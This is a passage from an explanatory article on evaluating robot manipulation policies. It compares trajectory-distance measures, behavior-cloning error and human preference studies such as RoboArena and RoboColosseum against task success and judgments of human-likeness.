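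The rankings determine which differences count, and the demonstrations provide a target. Without a target, a network needs far more rankings, because it has to learn from them alone how good every possible image is. Doubling the rankings to 300 improved direct prediction, but it still performed well below RAPL. With demonstrations, as few as 25 rankings were enough for a success rate of about 45%. A team that can collect thousands of rankings may therefore not need a reference, but few teams working with real robots can collect that many.

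The demonstrations may also speed up learning by showing a route. In the forbidden-zone task, agents reached a 70% success rate after 10 rounds of training with RAPL, compared with 100 rounds with the true reward, which penalized entering the zone but didn't show the way around it.

The reference also limits what rankings can achieve, because no run can score higher than an exact copy of it. If people want a smoother motion than the one in the demonstration, as in the household tasks that Hertel and colleagues studied, training can make the features insensitive to jerkiness, but a smooth run will then only tie with a jerky copy. A better solution is to use the highest-ranked run as the reference and replace it whenever the robot produces one that people like more.

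Better features do not fix the matching rule either. On the Meta-World tasks, ORCA did much better than OT with the same image encoder.

### Trajectory distances and human-likeness

Distances can also agree with human judgments when the simulator provides the exact state, so no encoder is needed. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained a simulated robot hand to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. Their method, macro action quantization (MAQ), compresses human demonstrations into a menu of 8 or 16 short action sequences. At each decision, the agent picks one, and a neural network turns it into the next 8 or 9 actions. The agent still learns from the task reward, but it can only move in ways that resemble pieces of the demonstrations.

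The researchers added MAQ to three standard learning algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD. They measured how close each agent came to three held-out human demonstrations per task, using dynamic time warping (DTW) and OT on both states and actions. They rescaled the results so that 1 means as close as human runs are to each other and 0 means as far as a random agent. None of the agents used these distances as a reward.

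Nineteen people then compared pairs of videos. In one test, they saw a human demonstration beside an agent's run and had to identify the human. In the other, both videos could come from agents, and they chose the more human-like one. The averages over the four tasks were:

| Agent | Closeness (DTW on states) | Mistaken for the human | Chosen as more human-like | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
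| MAQ+RLPD | 0.56 | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| MAQ+SAC | 0.56 | 34% | 61% | 28% |
| MAQ+IQL | 0.63 | 32% | 61% | 39% |
| Behavior cloning | 0.16 | 24% | 43% | 11% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 24% | 38% | 68% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 13% | 38% | 14% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% | 14% | 19% |

The three MAQ agents were closest to the demonstrations on all four distance measures, and the evaluators also found them the most human-like. Two unrelated rankings of seven agents would have the same top three only one time in 35. Across all seven agents, the rank correlation between DTW closeness and how often evaluators chose an agent's video as the more human-like is 0.85, compared with 0.33 for task success.

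Within each group, the distances match the human rankings less well. MAQ+IQL was the closest MAQ agent by all four measures, but evaluators found MAQ+RLPD more human-like. Of the four agents without MAQ, IQL was closest by every measure, yet evaluators mistook it for the human least often. Each agent appeared in at most 76 comparisons with a human video, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The study supports using DTW to separate clearly different kinds of movement, but not to choose between similar agents.

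The evaluators judged human-likeness, not preference. RLPD opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling, and one evaluator said it "opened the door rudely". But it was faster than MAQ+RLPD and succeeded about as often. A person carrying a heavy box might prefer the faster robot even if it looks less human.

In the hammer task, RLPD drove the nail in with a single hard blow and always succeeded. MAQ+IQL never finished in time, but four evaluators ranked it as the most human-like, as many as chose MAQ+RLPD. Someone who needed the nail driven in would probably not choose MAQ+IQL.

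### Copying actions and completing the task

Many manipulation policies learn by behavior cloning, which trains a network to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. A natural way to score such a policy is to average its error on demonstrations it hasn't seen. Like displacement error in driving, this is an open-loop measure.

A policy that matches a recording more closely can still do worse at the task. Suppose a recording has 100 commands, and the 50th closes the gripper on a cup. A policy that gets every other command right but never closes the gripper makes one error and never lifts the cup. A policy that closes the gripper one step late makes two errors, at the 50th and 51st commands, but probably lifts it.

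Behavior cloning did badly in both studies that included it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, its average success rate was 11%, the lowest of the seven agents. The version Guzey and colleagues tested on their real robot hand failed all 60 attempts because it quickly reached situations unlike the demonstrations and could not recover. Neither study reports behavior cloning's error on unseen demonstrations, so these results don't show how well that error would have predicted success.

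Guo and colleagues do report how closely the actions that agents carried out matched human actions after time alignment. Across the seven agents, the rank correlation between this closeness and success is only 0.25. The hammer task has the sharpest contrast:

| Agent | Closeness of actions (DTW) | Success at hammering |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD | 0.37 | 100% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 0.94 | 56% |
| MAQ+IQL | 0.92 | 0% |
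| MAQ+SAC | 0.91 | 0% |

Much of this contrast comes from the time limit. The human demonstrators took 451 steps on average, but the simulator stopped agents after 200, so an agent that copied human movements well was likely to run out of time. When the researchers allowed 450 steps, MAQ+RLPD's success rate rose from 56% to 72%. A team should check that its robot has enough time to finish at the demonstrator's pace before it concludes that copying is harmful.

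A robot can also stay close to the demonstrated behavior and still fail at the very end of a task. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five policies on the same 100 demonstrations of each task. In the laptop-closing task, one policy, MolmoAct2, brought the lid almost all the way down in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only seven. Most distances would score the 17 near misses almost as highly as the successes, because the lid's final position differs so little.

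### What evaluators prefer

Two large projects ask people to compare robot policies directly. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 612 comparisons of seven policies from evaluators at seven universities. An evaluator arranges objects, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which they are. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which is better and explains why.

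Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. DTW is also largely insensitive to differences in speed, and if the demonstrator was slow, average displacement error penalizes the faster movement that evaluators liked.

Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting rankings by progress and by preference side by side. They found that rankings from the pairwise choices matched progress scores from a much larger evaluation of 4,284 runs better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. This shows that preferences track progress well, but it does not show how well either one reflects what users at home would want.

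RoboColosseum works similarly on a larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites between September 17 and October 28, 2026. Paid operators tested eight AI systems on four types of robot in places such as homes, offices and factories. They recorded preferences, but the main ranking uses task success. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, so many comparisons were between two failures. In those cases, a preference may mostly reflect which robot got further rather than which one moved in a way people like.

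The systems included general-purpose AI models that control a robot without training on robot demonstrations for the test. In 901 comparisons with policies built for robots, these models made more progress in 394 and less in 265. It would be useful to know whether they move less like human demonstrators, because ranking by distance to a demonstration could then place them too low.

Neither project ranks policies by such a distance. Their evaluators invent tasks on the spot, so there is usually no demonstration to use as a reference. None of the manipulation studies described here reports how often the run closest to a demonstration is the one people prefer.

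Researchers could start with RoboColosseum's other set of trials, for which Nguyen and colleagues have 100 demonstrations and up to 125 runs by five policies on each of 15 robot-arm tasks. They could show people pairs of these runs, ask which they prefer, and count how often they choose the one closer to the demonstrations. Pairs in which both robots succeed would be the most informative, because people's choices would then depend on how the robots did the task, not on whether they finished it.
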